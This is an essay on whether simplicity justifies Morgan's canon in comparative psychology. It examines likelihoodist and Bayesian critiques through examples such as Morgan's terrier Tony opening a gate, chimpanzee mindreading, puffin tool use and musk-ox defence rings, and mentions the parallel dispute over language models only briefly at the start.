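# Does simplicity justify Morgan's canon? Likelihoodist and evidentialist criticisms, and what they imply for reading language models

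## What does Morgan's canon say, and why is it taken for a rule of simplicity?

Morgan's canon says that psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a sophisticated mental process when a less sophisticated one will do. Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a British philosopher and psychologist, gave the rule its standard form in 1894, and it became a founding principle of comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ across species. Researchers still invoke it, often as a case of Ockham's razor, the general principle that simpler hypotheses are preferable to more complex ones. Critics doubt that simplicity justifies the canon. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick concludes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that comparative psychology does not need it. There is a similar dispute about language models, the AI systems that produce text, whose behaviour some people explain by understanding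 and others by learned regularities in words.

In this debate, a higher explanation credits a creature with more sophisticated mental processes than a lower one does. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan said we must not explain what an animal does by "a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". Morgan worried that the word "faculty" suggested a mind divided into separate departments, and restated the rule in terms of processes in the second edition, of 1903. Under the new version, we must not attribute an animal's activity to higher processes if we can "fairly" attribute it to processes lower in "the scale of psychological evolution and development". Morgan also added that a higher interpretation of a particular act remains open "if we already have independent evidence" that the animal has the higher process.

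Because of the proviso, the canon governs only whether to credit a species with a capacity in the first place. Morgan considered the objection that the canon is ungenerous to animals, since decent people do not assume the lowest motive in a neighbour. He replied that we already know our neighbours are capable of both higher and lower motives, so either may lie behind a given deed. With an animal, we have yet to establish that it has the higher faculty at all. If separate experiments showed that dogs reason, a psychologist could then interpret an everyday trick as reasoning without breaking the rule.

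### A dog and a gate latch

George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin, collected reports of clever animals and tended to count any individual learning from experience as reason. Morgan admired Romanes but thought that this confused intelligence with reason. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, trace the distinction to a book that Morgan published in 1890–1. Morgan ranked instinct above simple reflexes. Instinct was coordinated behaviour that members of a species share and that needs little or no learning, such as a chick's accurate pecking moments after it hatches. Intelligence ranked next, and Morgan used the word narrowly to mean individual learning from experience. Reason ranked highest and required abstract concepts, which a creature can apply independently of what it is sensing at the time.

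Suppose a dog learns to enter a river upstream of where it wants to land. Romanes held that such a dog understands what a current does to a swimmer, while Morgan thought it may only have associated one entry point with ending up in the mud and another with a good landing. In 1890–1, Morgan advised readers to assume no more than this association unless well-observed facts required attributing reason to the dog. This advice was an early form of the canon.

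The best-known illustration is Morgan's own fox-terrier, Tony, who let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of an iron gate with his head. Morgan had watched this habit develop from a chance success, though a visitor might well have supposed that Tony understood how the latch held the gate. At first the dog ran up and down a low wall beside the gate, putting his head out between different bars and gazing at the road for three or four minutes. Eventually he happened to put his head under the latch and lifted it. He drew back and had begun to look out elsewhere when he noticed the gate swinging and ran out. From then on, Morgan waited for Tony to lift the latch himself. Tony chose the wrong gap less and less often, but it took him nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to go straight to the right one. In a later account, in *The Animal Mind*, Morgan added that a great many biscuits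 had failed to teach the dog to use his muzzle instead of the back of his head.

Morgan concluded that Tony acted from intelligence and never had any notion of why looking out at that spot led to the road. Following the canon, he asked whether one could fairly explain the behaviour without crediting the dog with a conception of means and end. But much of the support for his conclusion comes from the record of how Tony learned. A dog that understood what a latch does would hardly have needed a dozen outings to stop fumbling. In the later book, Morgan made the related point that observing an act once, however carefully, is not enough to interpret it.

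Psychologists now call this process associative learning. An animal forms an association when experience links one event with another, or an act with its result, so that the first comes to prompt an expectation or a response. The animal need not represent why the two go together. In experiments that Morgan later discussed, Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut hungry cats in small wooden cages with food in view outside. A cat clawed about until it happened to pull the loop or press the lever that released the door, and over many trials it stopped making the useless movements. In some cases Thorndike opened the door when the cat licked itself. The cats learned this too, although there was no mechanism for them to understand, and the lick tended to shrink to a trace of the full movement.

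The canon matters more to the choice of explanation when less is known about how a behavior developed. Andrew Wilson, a well-known writer, described a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and lost it each time in a drain at the end. One day the dog took a short cut to the drain and caught the rabbit there. Wilson inferred that the dog had worked out that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan answered that the sight of the rabbit could simply have reminded the dog of the drain, and that the canon made it "imperative" to accept this explanation. L. T. Hobhouse, who had run his own animal experiments, objected that the dog must also have expected to find the rabbit at the drain. Morgan agreed and counted such expectations as part of intelligence, so intelligence, the lower process in his scheme, is fairly sophisticated.

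### From Morgan's rule to Ockham's razor

Ockham's razor is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the razor). Morgan's canon sounds similar, since under either rule an inquirer assumes no more than the facts require. In *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, Thomas (1998) finds psychologists treating the canon as a rule of parsimony, or simplicity, as early as 1899. Thomas blames much of the later confusion on E. G. Boring, whose *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) presented the canon as the law of parsimony applied to animals. In 1928, a critic named Adams claimed both that Morgan plainly intended the canon as an adaptation of that law and that the canon has no relation to it.

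Parsimony is still the dominant interpretation of Morgan's canon, according to the entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which draws on a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists. *Of Parrots and Parsimony* (Welsh, 2010), for example, introduces the canon as "a specific restating of Occam's Razor".

But Morgan had considered the point in the chapter that introduced the canon, and had reached the opposite conclusion. Morgan asked whether the rule might make us overlook the simplest explanation, and granted that it often seems simpler to explain an animal's cleverness as the direct product of reason than as the complex result of practical experience. In Tony's case, "He understands latches" is a short explanation, while the associative account needs the wall, the lucky lift, the wrong gaps and the dozen outings. But Morgan replied that simplicity is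 "no necessary criterion" of an explanation's truth. Scientists reject creation by divine fiat, though it is simpler than evolution, and they reject a sudden rift in the earth's crust as the origin of the canyon of the Colorado, though it is simpler than a river wearing away rock for ages.

Another reply in the same passage gives some support to reading the canon as a rule of simplicity. Morgan observed that explaining behaviour by intellect is simple only if one has already assumed that the animal has a complex mind, and nobody is entitled to assume that without sound inductive grounds. The lower explanation is then simpler in one respect, because it involves a less complex agent. Morgan even wrote of "the simpler exercise of intelligence" when discussing the rabbit and the drain. Readers looking for Ockham's razor in the book could find support in such phrases.

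Morgan argued for the canon from evolution, not from simplicity. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think his argument is better than most philosophers have allowed. Calling the canon a rule of simplicity therefore replaces Morgan's justification with another one, which needs its own defense. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, goes further and argues that psychologists have misunderstood the rule and applied it in settings for which Morgan never meant it.

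### Four readings and two razors

People who agree on the wording can still disagree about what the canon requires of them. Fitzpatrick separates four readings:

- Under the Prohibitive Canon, psychologists must never explain animal behaviour by thoughts, beliefs or other mental states. Behaviourists, who wanted a psychology of observable behaviour alone, presented Morgan in this light in the early twentieth century.
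- Under the Conservative Canon, one should accept the lowest explanation that fits the data, though new data may overturn it.
- Under the Restraining Canon, one should withhold the higher explanation while a lower one is available. Nothing obliges one to endorse the lower explanation in the meantime.
- The Cautionary Canon is only a reminder, mostly for students, that earlier researchers jumped to higher explanations too fast. The stock example is Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact responding to people's unwitting cues.

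The Prohibitive reading is the furthest from Morgan, whose proviso leaves room for higher explanations. Most of the current dispute concerns the Conservative and Restraining readings, which are easy to confuse because both stop a researcher from announcing that an animal has the higher capacity. Only the Conservative reading allows the researcher to conclude that the animal lacks it. Fitzpatrick cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2008 that one can explain the experiments on animal metacognition, the capacity to think about one's own mental states, without supposing that the animals have it. Carruthers then provisionally concluded that they lack it, which follows the Conservative reading. Someone following the Restraining reading would have left the question open.

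Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, has drawn much the same line within Ockham's razor. Velasco explains the distinction in a review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors* in the journal *Mind*. When the evidence does not discriminate between "X exists" and "X does not exist", one should affirm that X does not exist under the razor of denial, but suspend judgment about both claims under the razor of silence. The difference parallels that between atheism and agnosticism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the razor, B. F. Skinner's methodological behaviourism, for instance, was silent about inner states but did not deny that they exist.

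Let X be a higher mental process in some animal. The Conservative Canon is then a razor of denial, and the Restraining Canon is close to a razor of silence. The latter two differ slightly because someone who suspends judgment on whether Tony reasons also may not declare that he merely associates, whereas the Restraining Canon puts an explicit burden only on the person who says that he reasons.

The same encyclopedia entry takes Morgan to mean denial, while Fitzpatrick thinks that Morgan equivocated. The text supports Fitzpatrick. In the chapter on the canon, Morgan says that we are bound "not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" until good reasons appear, which is advice to keep silent. In the rabbit case, though, the canon obliges us to accept the lower explanation. The book's last page, which Thomas quotes, contains both attitudes. Morgan denies that animals reason, "in no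 dogmatic spirit", because the evidence so far is not sufficient to justify the hypothesis that they do, but this reason would support only silence.

### Orders of intentionality

Morgan's scale of instinct, intelligence and reason is rough, and many researchers now use a more exact one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), Dennett offered researchers a way to describe animal behaviour without first committing to a model of how the animals process information. His example was the apparently communicative behaviour of vervet monkeys. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, and the scale ranks mental states by what they are about.

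Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* defines orders of intentionality using the example of a dog, Fido, and his owner, Louise. A first-order mental state is not about any mental state. Fido's belief that there is a bone in the backyard is first-order. A second-order state is about a first-order one. Fido's belief that Louise sees him digging is second-order. Louise's belief that Fido realises she is watching is third-order, and so on. An organism has intentionality of a given order if it has at least one mental state of that order, and zero-order intentionality if it has no mental states at all. Researchers usually place thermostats at zero, credit monkeys and apes with at least the first order, and argue over whether these animals reach the second.

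Cognitive scientists have used this scale to formulate the principle of conservatism, which holds that we should prefer explanations of behaviour that use lower-order intentionality to those that use higher-order intentionality. Suppose Fido stops digging whenever Louise comes outside. He may believe that she sees him, or he may only expect a scolding when she is in the yard. Under this principle, we should prefer the second explanation, because it attributes to Fido an expectation about what Louise will do rather than a belief about what she sees.

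Conservatism in this sense is closely related to Morgan's canon but not equivalent to it. If Tony had understood how the latch held the gate, his belief would have been first-order, because it would have been about a latch and not a mind. A simple expectation that the gate would open would also have been first-order. Morgan's question was which of the two Tony had, and Dennett's orders cannot distinguish them. The orders suit disputes over whether an animal represents a mind, its own or another's.

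Sober reports that conservatism, like Morgan's canon, is usually defended as an application of Ockham's razor. On this view, the razor is a sound principle of scientific inference, so cognitive scientists need no special reason to prefer lower-order hypotheses. Sober examined how conservatism is connected to the razor and came to think that conservatism needs refinement.

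## When does evidence favour one explanation of behaviour over another?

Sober's alternative to a standing preference for lower explanations starts from the law of likelihood. Under this law, evidence E favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if P(E | A) > P(E | B), where P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is true. Statisticians call P(E | A) the likelihood of A, and they measure how strongly E favours A over B by the ratio of A's likelihood to B's. The law applies in the same way whether A is the higher or the lower explanation. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, applies it to the question of whether chimpanzees form beliefs about the mental states of others.

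The idea was in use before it had a name. In 1777 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a target at which one of two archers, a master or a novice, had been shooting. The arrows cluster around the bullseye, which would be very improbable if the novice had shot them, so they favour the master. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1972) tells this history in a review of *Likelihood*, a book by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards. R. A. Fisher named the concept in the 1920s but never settled whether scientists could rest their inferences on it alone. Hacking stated the law of likelihood in 1965, Edwards based a whole method on it in 1972, and the statistician Richard Royall defended it at length in 1997. The view that likelihoods alone measure evidential support is now called likelihoodism.

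### Evidence, belief and action

A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be improbable. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, gives the example of a tuberculosis test that is 99 per cent accurate both for people with the disease and for people without it. A positive result is 99 times as probable if the person has tuberculosis as if they don't, so it strongly favours the hypothesis that they have it. But by Tokhadze's figure, only about 9 in 100,000 people in England have tuberculosis. If we tested 100,000 people at random, we would expect about nine true positives and a thousand false ones, so someone who tests positive has less than a 1 per cent chance of having it.

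Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, connects the two quantities. For a pair of hypotheses it takes this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds, P(A | E) / P(B | E), are how many times as probable A is as B once the evidence is in. The prior odds, P(A) / P(B), are the same comparison before the evidence is in. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of A divided by that of B. In the tuberculosis case, the posterior odds are 99 times roughly 9 in 100,000, or about 0.009. The formula comes from writing out the ordinary theorem for each hypothesis and dividing one by the other. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, cancels, so there is no need to work it out. Doing so would require a likelihood for every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Sober remarks in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations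 of Simplicity* that general relativity may fix how probable some observations are, but its negation does not.

Royall separated three questions that people tend to confuse: which hypothesis the present data support, what one should believe, and what one should do. Sober opens the first chapter of *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) with these questions. Likelihoods are enough to answer the first. Belief also depends on prior probabilities, and action depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are as well. A doctor may reasonably prescribe a harmless drug on a positive test without knowing how rare the disease is. Similarly, Morgan could have bolted the gate to keep his dog Tony out of the road without settling what Tony understood.

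### The gate latch in numbers

Suppose there are two rival explanations of Tony's trick. One is trial and error, in which he made the right movement by accident and formed an association. The other is insight, in which he understood that lifting the latch frees the gate. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability on trial and error | Probability on insight | Likelihood ratio |
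|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent opening | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1, favouring neither |
| Slow, gradual improvement up to fluency | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 for trial and error |
| Sudden fluency after one success | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 for insight |

The first row applies to a visitor who sees only the finished trick. Either kind of dog would open the gate smoothly by then, so the performance favours neither account. Morgan had the evidence in the second row, because he had watched the dog fumble for nearly three weeks. His record of slow improvement includes the smooth performance at the end, so the second row replaces the first, and the evidence favours trial and error by a factor of 6.

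The evidence here favours the lower explanation even without the canon. Morgan invoked the canon because someone might object that we can't decide between the two views, since nobody can ascertain what passed through the dog's mind. But his subsequent description of how the habit developed was enough to decide between them. If Tony had gone straight to the latch on the second outing, the same rule for weighing evidence would have favoured insight.

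Another of Morgan's experiments with Tony can be analysed in the same way. Morgan threw a rubber ball into a corner where two surfaces met at a right angle, so that it bounced to the left. By the fourth day Tony was taking a short cut to meet it. On the fifth day Morgan threw it against the other surface. Tony ran to the old place and searched for eleven minutes before he found the ball. Much the same happened in three repetitions. Tony then learned the short cut to the right, and was baffled when the ball went left again. A dog that had associated a place with the ball would behave this way, whereas one that understood how the direction of a throw governs the rebound would probably have adjusted.

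Likelihoods can also favour an explanation lower than trial-and-error learning. Morgan's student Edward Shellard watched a staghound that let itself into a yard by scratching all over the door until a paw happened to strike the latch. After about three years it was no quicker. That would be very surprising if the dog understood latches, but also surprising if it was learning by trial and error, which should have improved its aim. The record best fits a dog that scratched at doors when impatient and did not learn where to aim.

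When two observations are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Tony never learned to lift the latch with his muzzle. If that failure has a probability of 0.8 under trial and error and 0.4 under insight (these numbers are also invented), its ratio is 2, and the combined ratio is 6 × 2 = 12. Edwards preferred to take natural logarithms so that the support from separate observations adds up, here 1.79 + 0.69 = 2.48.

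Royall proposed likelihood ratios of 8 and 32 as benchmarks for the strength of evidence, which *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) calls moderate and strong. The values come from an example in which balls are drawn from one of two urns, one all white and the other half white. Each white ball drawn doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give 8 and five give 32. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes the values as "quite arbitrary" and points out that anyone who quotes them assumes a universal scale for evidence.

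Hacking doubted that a given likelihood ratio always means the same strength of evidence. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 and the enemy captures tank 2176. If every tank is equally likely to be captured, this capture is about 1.4 times as probable if there are exactly 2,176 tanks as it is if there are 3,000. Two hypotheses about the width of a grating could have the same ratio, but Hacking saw no reason to say that the support was the same in both cases. Edwards thought that scientists would learn from experience what the numbers mean, as people used to Fahrenheit learn what 30°C feels like. Vieland (2016) accepts Hacking's objection but argues that the problem can be solved. Until it is, a ratio of 6 from a gate and a ratio of 6 from a chimpanzee experiment need not be equally strong evidence, even though each clearly favours one hypothesis.

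### Why a tie does not favour the lower explanation

The visitor's observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and seeing Tony open the gate gives the visitor no reason to move toward either account. Yet the Conservative Canon requires the visitor to accept trial and error in this situation. Fitzpatrick objects that this means accepting an associative explanation, even provisionally, "not because it is better supported by the data" but because the data favour neither explanation. If the worry is that people credit animals with too much, staying neutral already guards against that.

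Sober uses probability to argue for staying silent in such cases. Let A be the claim that Tony formed an association and B the claim that he also understands the latch. Whatever the evidence, "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, so someone who asserts only A runs no greater risk of error than someone who asserts both. Someone who denies B, however, asserts "A and not B", which need not be more probable than "A and B". Suppose "A and B" has a probability of 0.5 and "A and not B" has a probability of 0.3. A alone then has a probability of 0.8, so staying silent about B is the safest position, and denying B is riskier than crediting Tony with understanding.

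Two explanations with equal likelihoods can still differ in probability. A tuberculosis test that came out positive equally often in the sick and the healthy would be useless, but it would still be reasonable to believe that a randomly chosen person in England didn't have the disease. Similarly, a visitor who watched Tony and had good grounds for thinking that few dogs understand latches could believe that he learned by trial and error. That belief would rest on the prior probability, which would need its own defence. Without such grounds, the visitor should suspend judgement.

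### Hypotheses too vague to have a likelihood

Assigning a real likelihood to "trial and error" is harder than inventing one, because the hypothesis covers both a dog that needs thirty lucky lifts before it forms the habit and a dog that needs two. The slow record has a very different probability under each version. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite. Its likelihood is the average of its versions' likelihoods, weighted by how probable each version is if the hypothesis is true.

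Suppose a slow-learning dog would produce Morgan's record with probability 0.8 and a fast-learning one with probability 0.2. If slow learners are twice as probable as fast ones, the average is 0.6, as in the table. If fast learners are twice as probable, the average is 0.4, and the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 4. Insight also covers different possibilities, since a dog might come to understand the latch only after weeks of fumbling. If the record has a probability of 0.3 under that version, the evidence favours it over the fast-learning associative version, under which the probability is 0.2. So "some associative process" has no definite likelihood until someone specifies the process and how fast it works, and the same is true of "some understanding".

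The weights are a kind of prior probability, which likelihoodists had hoped to do without. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes the Bayes factor, which averages over such a prior, as one possible extension of the likelihood ratio to composite hypotheses. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* adopts another, a generalised law of likelihood proposed independently by Bickel and by Zhang and Zhang, which compares the best-fitting version of each hypothesis. For Tony, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 in favour of trial and error. This method avoids the weights but favours vague hypotheses, because the more versions a hypothesis covers, the better its best version is likely to fit.

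Sober's answer is to make the hypothesis definite by adding assumptions that have independent support. Brigandt's *Critical Notice*, a review of *Evidence and Evolution*, illustrates this with intelligent design. The claim that some intelligence influenced the history of life gives no probability to any observation by itself. It has a likelihood only when combined with assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities, and those assumptions need evidence other than the features the designer is supposed to explain.

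Trial and error does better by this standard. The progress of Thorndike's cats, especially those released for licking themselves, gives some idea of what associative learning looks like, though cats in a cage may differ from a terrier in a garden. Nobody had a dog known to understand latches whose learning could be compared with Tony's, so the table's 0.1 for insight is less reliable than its 0.6 for trial and error.

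### Comparing without endorsing

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2014), in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, objects that a merely comparative report doesn't establish whether the evidence is for or against either hypothesis. Both may be poor, and it is unclear which alternative to compare a hypothesis with. It would be useful to be able to reject a hypothesis simply because it makes the data improbable.

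Tokhadze uses an example to show why we can't reject a hypothesis just because it makes an observation improbable. Suppose two people share a copy of a gene variant that only 1 person in 10,000 carries. If they are siblings, the probability is about 0.5 × 0.0001, or 1 in 20,000. If they are unrelated, it is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million. The observation favours the sibling hypothesis by a factor of 5,000, even though it is very improbable on that hypothesis. In the same way, the exact sequence of gaps through which Tony put his head is improbable on any account of his mind. This counts against trial and error only if a rival explanation makes the sequence more probable.

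Mayo is right, though, that the choice of rival matters. A ratio of 6 over insight has no bearing on whether Tony copied Morgan. Morgan did consider imitation, noting that Tony had had chances to see him lift the latch but at first "did not specially look out at or near the gate". This is evidence against imitation, separate from the evidence of Tony's slow learning.

The rival hypotheses should also be mutually exclusive. Brigandt cites an objection by Branden Fitelson, which a pack of cards can illustrate. Someone draws a card and reports that it is a spade. "It is the ace of spades" has a likelihood of 1, and "it is black" has a likelihood of one half. By the law, the report therefore favours the ace, even though it proves that the card is black and leaves the ace doubtful. Applying the law only to hypotheses that cannot both be true avoids this problem. A dog with insight would also form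 associations, so the lower hypothesis about Tony must be that he formed associations but did not understand.

### From evidence to belief

Mayo objects in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that, once the data are in, anyone can write a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. One could propose that Tony's past associations made it certain that he would try exactly those gaps in that order. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, which no other account of the dog's behaviour can exceed. Royall replies that the objection rests on confusing evidence with belief, because the data may favour a tailor-made hypothesis over its rivals even if that hypothesis remains implausible.

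Gandenberger (2016), in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, turns that reply against likelihoodism. If strong evidence does not justify belief, scientists need something more, and Gandenberger argues that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without prior probabilities. Tokhadze illustrates the problem with a machine that selects tickets from an urn of ten. It may choose at random, giving each ticket a 50 per cent chance, or it may be bound to select some fixed set. On the first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. Since there are 1,024 possible selections, this result is 1,024 times more probable if the machine was bound to pick those four than if it chose at random. But some hypothesis of this kind would have had the same advantage whatever the machine selected, so the first run is no reason to believe this one.

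Tokhadze answers that the likelihood ratio needed for belief can vary from case to case. Here one could require a ratio above 1,024 and wait for a second run. If the same four tickets came up again, the ratio would rise to more than a million. This works, but the choice of threshold needs a justification, which the odds formula provides. Suppose one initially considers a random machine and a fixed one equally probable, and divides the probability of a fixed machine evenly among the 1,024 sets it might be bound to select. The hypothesis that it is bound to any particular set then starts out 1,024 times less probable than randomness. The first run makes "bound to pick 0, 4, 6 and 8" as probable as randomness, and a matching second run makes it 1,024 times more probable.

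A Bayesian always reasons this way. Suppose one Bayesian, impressed by Thorndike's cats, starts with odds of 9 to 1 for trial and error over insight, and another, closer to Romanes, starts with odds of 1 to 9. Seeing Tony open the gate changes neither one's odds. Morgan's record of slow improvement, with a ratio of 6, raises the first Bayesian's odds to 54 to 1 and the second's to 2 to 3, so the second still leans toward insight. They still disagree about Tony, although they agree on how strongly the record favours trial and error. A likelihoodist reports the factor of 6 and does not try to settle their disagreement.

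Sober is a Bayesian in some cases and a likelihoodist in others. He recommends using prior probabilities when scientists can defend them empirically, for example with the frequency of a disease. Otherwise he advises scientists to "change the subject" from what to believe to which hypothesis the evidence favours. Brigandt doubts that scientists keep the two questions separate in practice, since they tend to accept a hypothesis when they read that the evidence favours it. Tokhadze objects that frequencies are unavailable for most scientific theories, so Sober's advice would leave scientists silent about what to believe most of the time. It would certainly do so for animal minds, because nobody can count the species that have insight until researchers agree on how to detect it.

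Tokhadze proposes a middle way, in which we can conclude that A is more probable than B with only a rough idea of the ratio of their priors, without knowing either value. If insight and trial and error were about equally plausible at the start, a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of trial and error would make it the more probable explanation. But Tokhadze allows simplicity, along with predictive accuracy and explanatory scope, to count in judging the ratio of priors. A defender of Morgan's canon could therefore accept the law of likelihood and still argue that the lower explanation deserves a higher prior because it is simpler.

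## Is a lower mental explanation a simpler one?

Simplicity can raise the prior probability of lower explanations only if they are simpler than higher ones, and whether they are depends on what one counts. Fitzpatrick, a critic of the canon since 2008, points out that there are many ways to compare the simplicity of explanations of behaviour, and that many of them conflict with the Conservative Canon. The table applies four of these comparisons to two explanations of how Tony the terrier came to open a gate: trial and error, and understanding the latch.

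| What one counts | The simpler explanation has | Simpler account of Tony |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of process | the fewest distinct mental processes | Trial and error, if a dog that understands latches also forms associations |
| Sophistication | the least sophisticated process | Trial and error |
| Learning history | the fewest assumptions about the animal's past experience | Insight, which needs no long run of failures and lucky lifts |
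| Evolutionary change | the fewest changes in the course of evolution | Depends on what Tony's relatives understand |

The Conservative Canon takes only sophistication into account. Anyone who defends it with Ockham's razor therefore has to explain why sophistication matters more than the other measures. A general preference for simplicity can't settle this, because it applies equally to every row of the table.

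Counting kinds of process often gives the same result as ranking them by sophistication. Clatterbuck and Sober note that Morgan assumed an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, so crediting an animal with the higher faculty always adds to the total. But the results can differ when an explanation has to cover several tasks. Hare, Call and Tomasello found that a subordinate chimpanzee competing for food with a dominant one avoided the pieces its rival could see and went for those that were hidden from it. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, describes how both sides in the ensuing debate appealed to parsimony. Tomasello and Call counted rules across tasks. They favoured mindreading, in which the chimpanzee represents what its rival sees, because this one ability would account for many behaviours that otherwise each need their own rule. Povinelli and Vonk counted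 steps within a single task. They favoured behaviour-reading, in which the chimpanzee represents only regularities in what its rival does, because a mindreader has to keep track of behaviour as well and so needs an extra step.

Even for a single task, the higher explanation can be simpler because it needs fewer assumptions about the animal's learning history. An associative explanation requires the animal to have had suitable experiences, and if nobody observed them, its proponents have to assume they happened. Voudouris (2026), in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, cites Premack and Woodruff (1978), who regarded theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states, as the simpler hypothesis for this kind of reason.

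### Puffins and jays

Voudouris lists nine definitions of simplicity that comparative psychologists have used, and shows how they conflict in a recent dispute about puffins. In 2020 Fayet, Hansen and Biro reported that two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland four years later, had apparently scratched themselves with sticks. The researchers interpreted this as tool use. Farrar offered the "simple and likely" alternative that a puffin was playing with a stick and scratched itself by accident.

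The accident is the simpler explanation if simpler means relying on the more widespread process, since birds often scratch themselves with their beaks and few species use tools. But there is a good case for tool use if simpler means requiring the least beyond what the species can already do. Puffins build nests, which takes fine motor control and some grasp of what different materials are good for.

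Other facts from the exchange are more helpful. Puffins usually line their nests with soft material, and the Welsh bird was on the water, far from any active nest site, so it is doubtful that the sticks were for nests. But Auersperg and colleagues had photographs of puffins carrying sticks in the nesting season. Farrar also noted that both birds scratched places within easy reach, whereas other animals that use tools on their bodies use them on places they can't otherwise reach. We can ask how probable each of these facts is under each explanation without deciding which explanation is simpler.

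The data on food-storing birds do not distinguish between the explanations. Clayton and Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and kibble in different places, then fed them one of the two foods until they no longer wanted it. The jays then searched mainly where they had hidden the other food, even when the experimenters had secretly removed that food. Many researchers took such results as evidence of episodic memory, the ability to relive past events. In 2023 Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built two computer models of the birds, and both could account for the results of 28 experiments.

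In the Planning-By-Replay Model, the bird keeps a list of memories of earlier retrievals, each with a time attached, and compares its present situation with them before it hides more food. The Plastic Caching Model has no such memories. A successful retrieval strengthens the bird's preference for hiding food in that tray, and an unsuccessful one weakens it. Brea and colleagues call Plastic Caching "simple associative learning" and describe replay as a higher process. Yet both models have three modules. They share the ones for hunger and for associating foods with places, and differ only in the one that controls hiding. The models are equally simple if we count modules, but Plastic Caching is simpler if we judge by sophistication. Anyone who accepts Plastic Caching based on these 28 experiments is therefore relying on a choice of how to measure simplicity.

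Two other definitions on Voudouris's list are less obviously arbitrary because they refer to facts about nature. One counts a process as simpler if it is more widespread among animals, and the other if it evolved earlier. Voudouris draws on a 2014 paper by Meketa, who argued that a blanket preference for the simplest cognitive hypothesis has no justification. Meketa objected that psychologists can call associative learning widespread only if they already prefer associative explanations wherever those fit the data. Associative explanations may fit in many species, but other explanations may also fit. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, for instance, have proposed an information-processing account of some standard conditioning results. If psychologists count associative learning as common because they treated it as the default, they cannot then justify the default by saying that it is common.

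Meketa objects to the definition by age because evolution does not steadily add sophistication. The flightless cormorant descends from birds that could fly, so a more recent trait can be less complex than the one it replaced. Functionally identical systems can also evolve separately, as placentas have in mammals, amphibians, reptiles and several groups of fish. The age of a process in one lineage is therefore a poor guide to its complexity.

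### Why parsimony needs assumptions about the subject

Sober, in *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, gives a general reason why counting processes or changes isn't enough to decide between hypotheses. Simplicity can make a hypothesis more probable only by affecting its likelihood or its prior probability, and whether it does either depends on facts about the subject under study. Sober thinks philosophers are wrong to look for a single principle of parsimony that holds in every science. He compares his objection to Aristotle's complaint about Plato's idea of the Good, that a good general and a good flute player need not share any quality that makes them both good.

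One of Sober's examples involves Morgan's canon directly. When wolves attack, musk oxen form a ring with the adult males outside and the females and young inside. Some biologists would explain this by group selection: groups that formed rings survived better and founded more new groups. In 1966, the biologist George C. Williams proposed instead that each ox does what is best for itself. Wolves are small enough for a large male to fight but big enough that a smaller ox should flee, so a ring forms even though no ox acts for the good of the group. Williams cited Morgan's canon in support of lower-level explanations and preferred this one because he considered it more parsimonious.

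When musk oxen form a defensive ring against wolves, the behaviour could be explained by individual selection or by group selection. Sober asks why the greater parsimony of the individual-selection explanation should make it more plausible. Both hypotheses would explain the ring, so their likelihoods are the same and the difference must come from their priors. Behaviour that harms the individual but benefits the group can evolve by group selection only under special conditions. Groups must differ in how many self-sacrificing members they contain, and they must die out or found new groups before selfish members take over within each one. If populations rarely meet these conditions, group selection has a low prior probability. This argument rests on a biological claim about populations, so it loses its force for any species that meets the conditions.

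Read this way, Williams's argument is respectable. A similar defence of Morgan's canon would have to identify some fact about animals that makes higher processes improbable, and it would apply only where that fact held. Sober reports that Fitzpatrick assesses the preference for lower-order explanations in this way, by looking for the background theory behind it. Sober has since also explored a more general approach, based on counting a model's adjustable parameters.

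Parsimony can affect likelihoods too. Biologists who reconstruct family trees use cladistic parsimony, under which the best hypothesis is the one that requires the fewest evolutionary changes to produce the traits we observe. Sparrows and pigeons have wings and iguanas don't. Suppose the common ancestor of all three had none. If sparrows and pigeons are each other's closest relatives, wings need only have evolved once, in an ancestor the two shared. If sparrows are closer to iguanas, wings must have evolved at least twice, or evolved once and then disappeared. Cladistic parsimony therefore favours grouping sparrows with pigeons.

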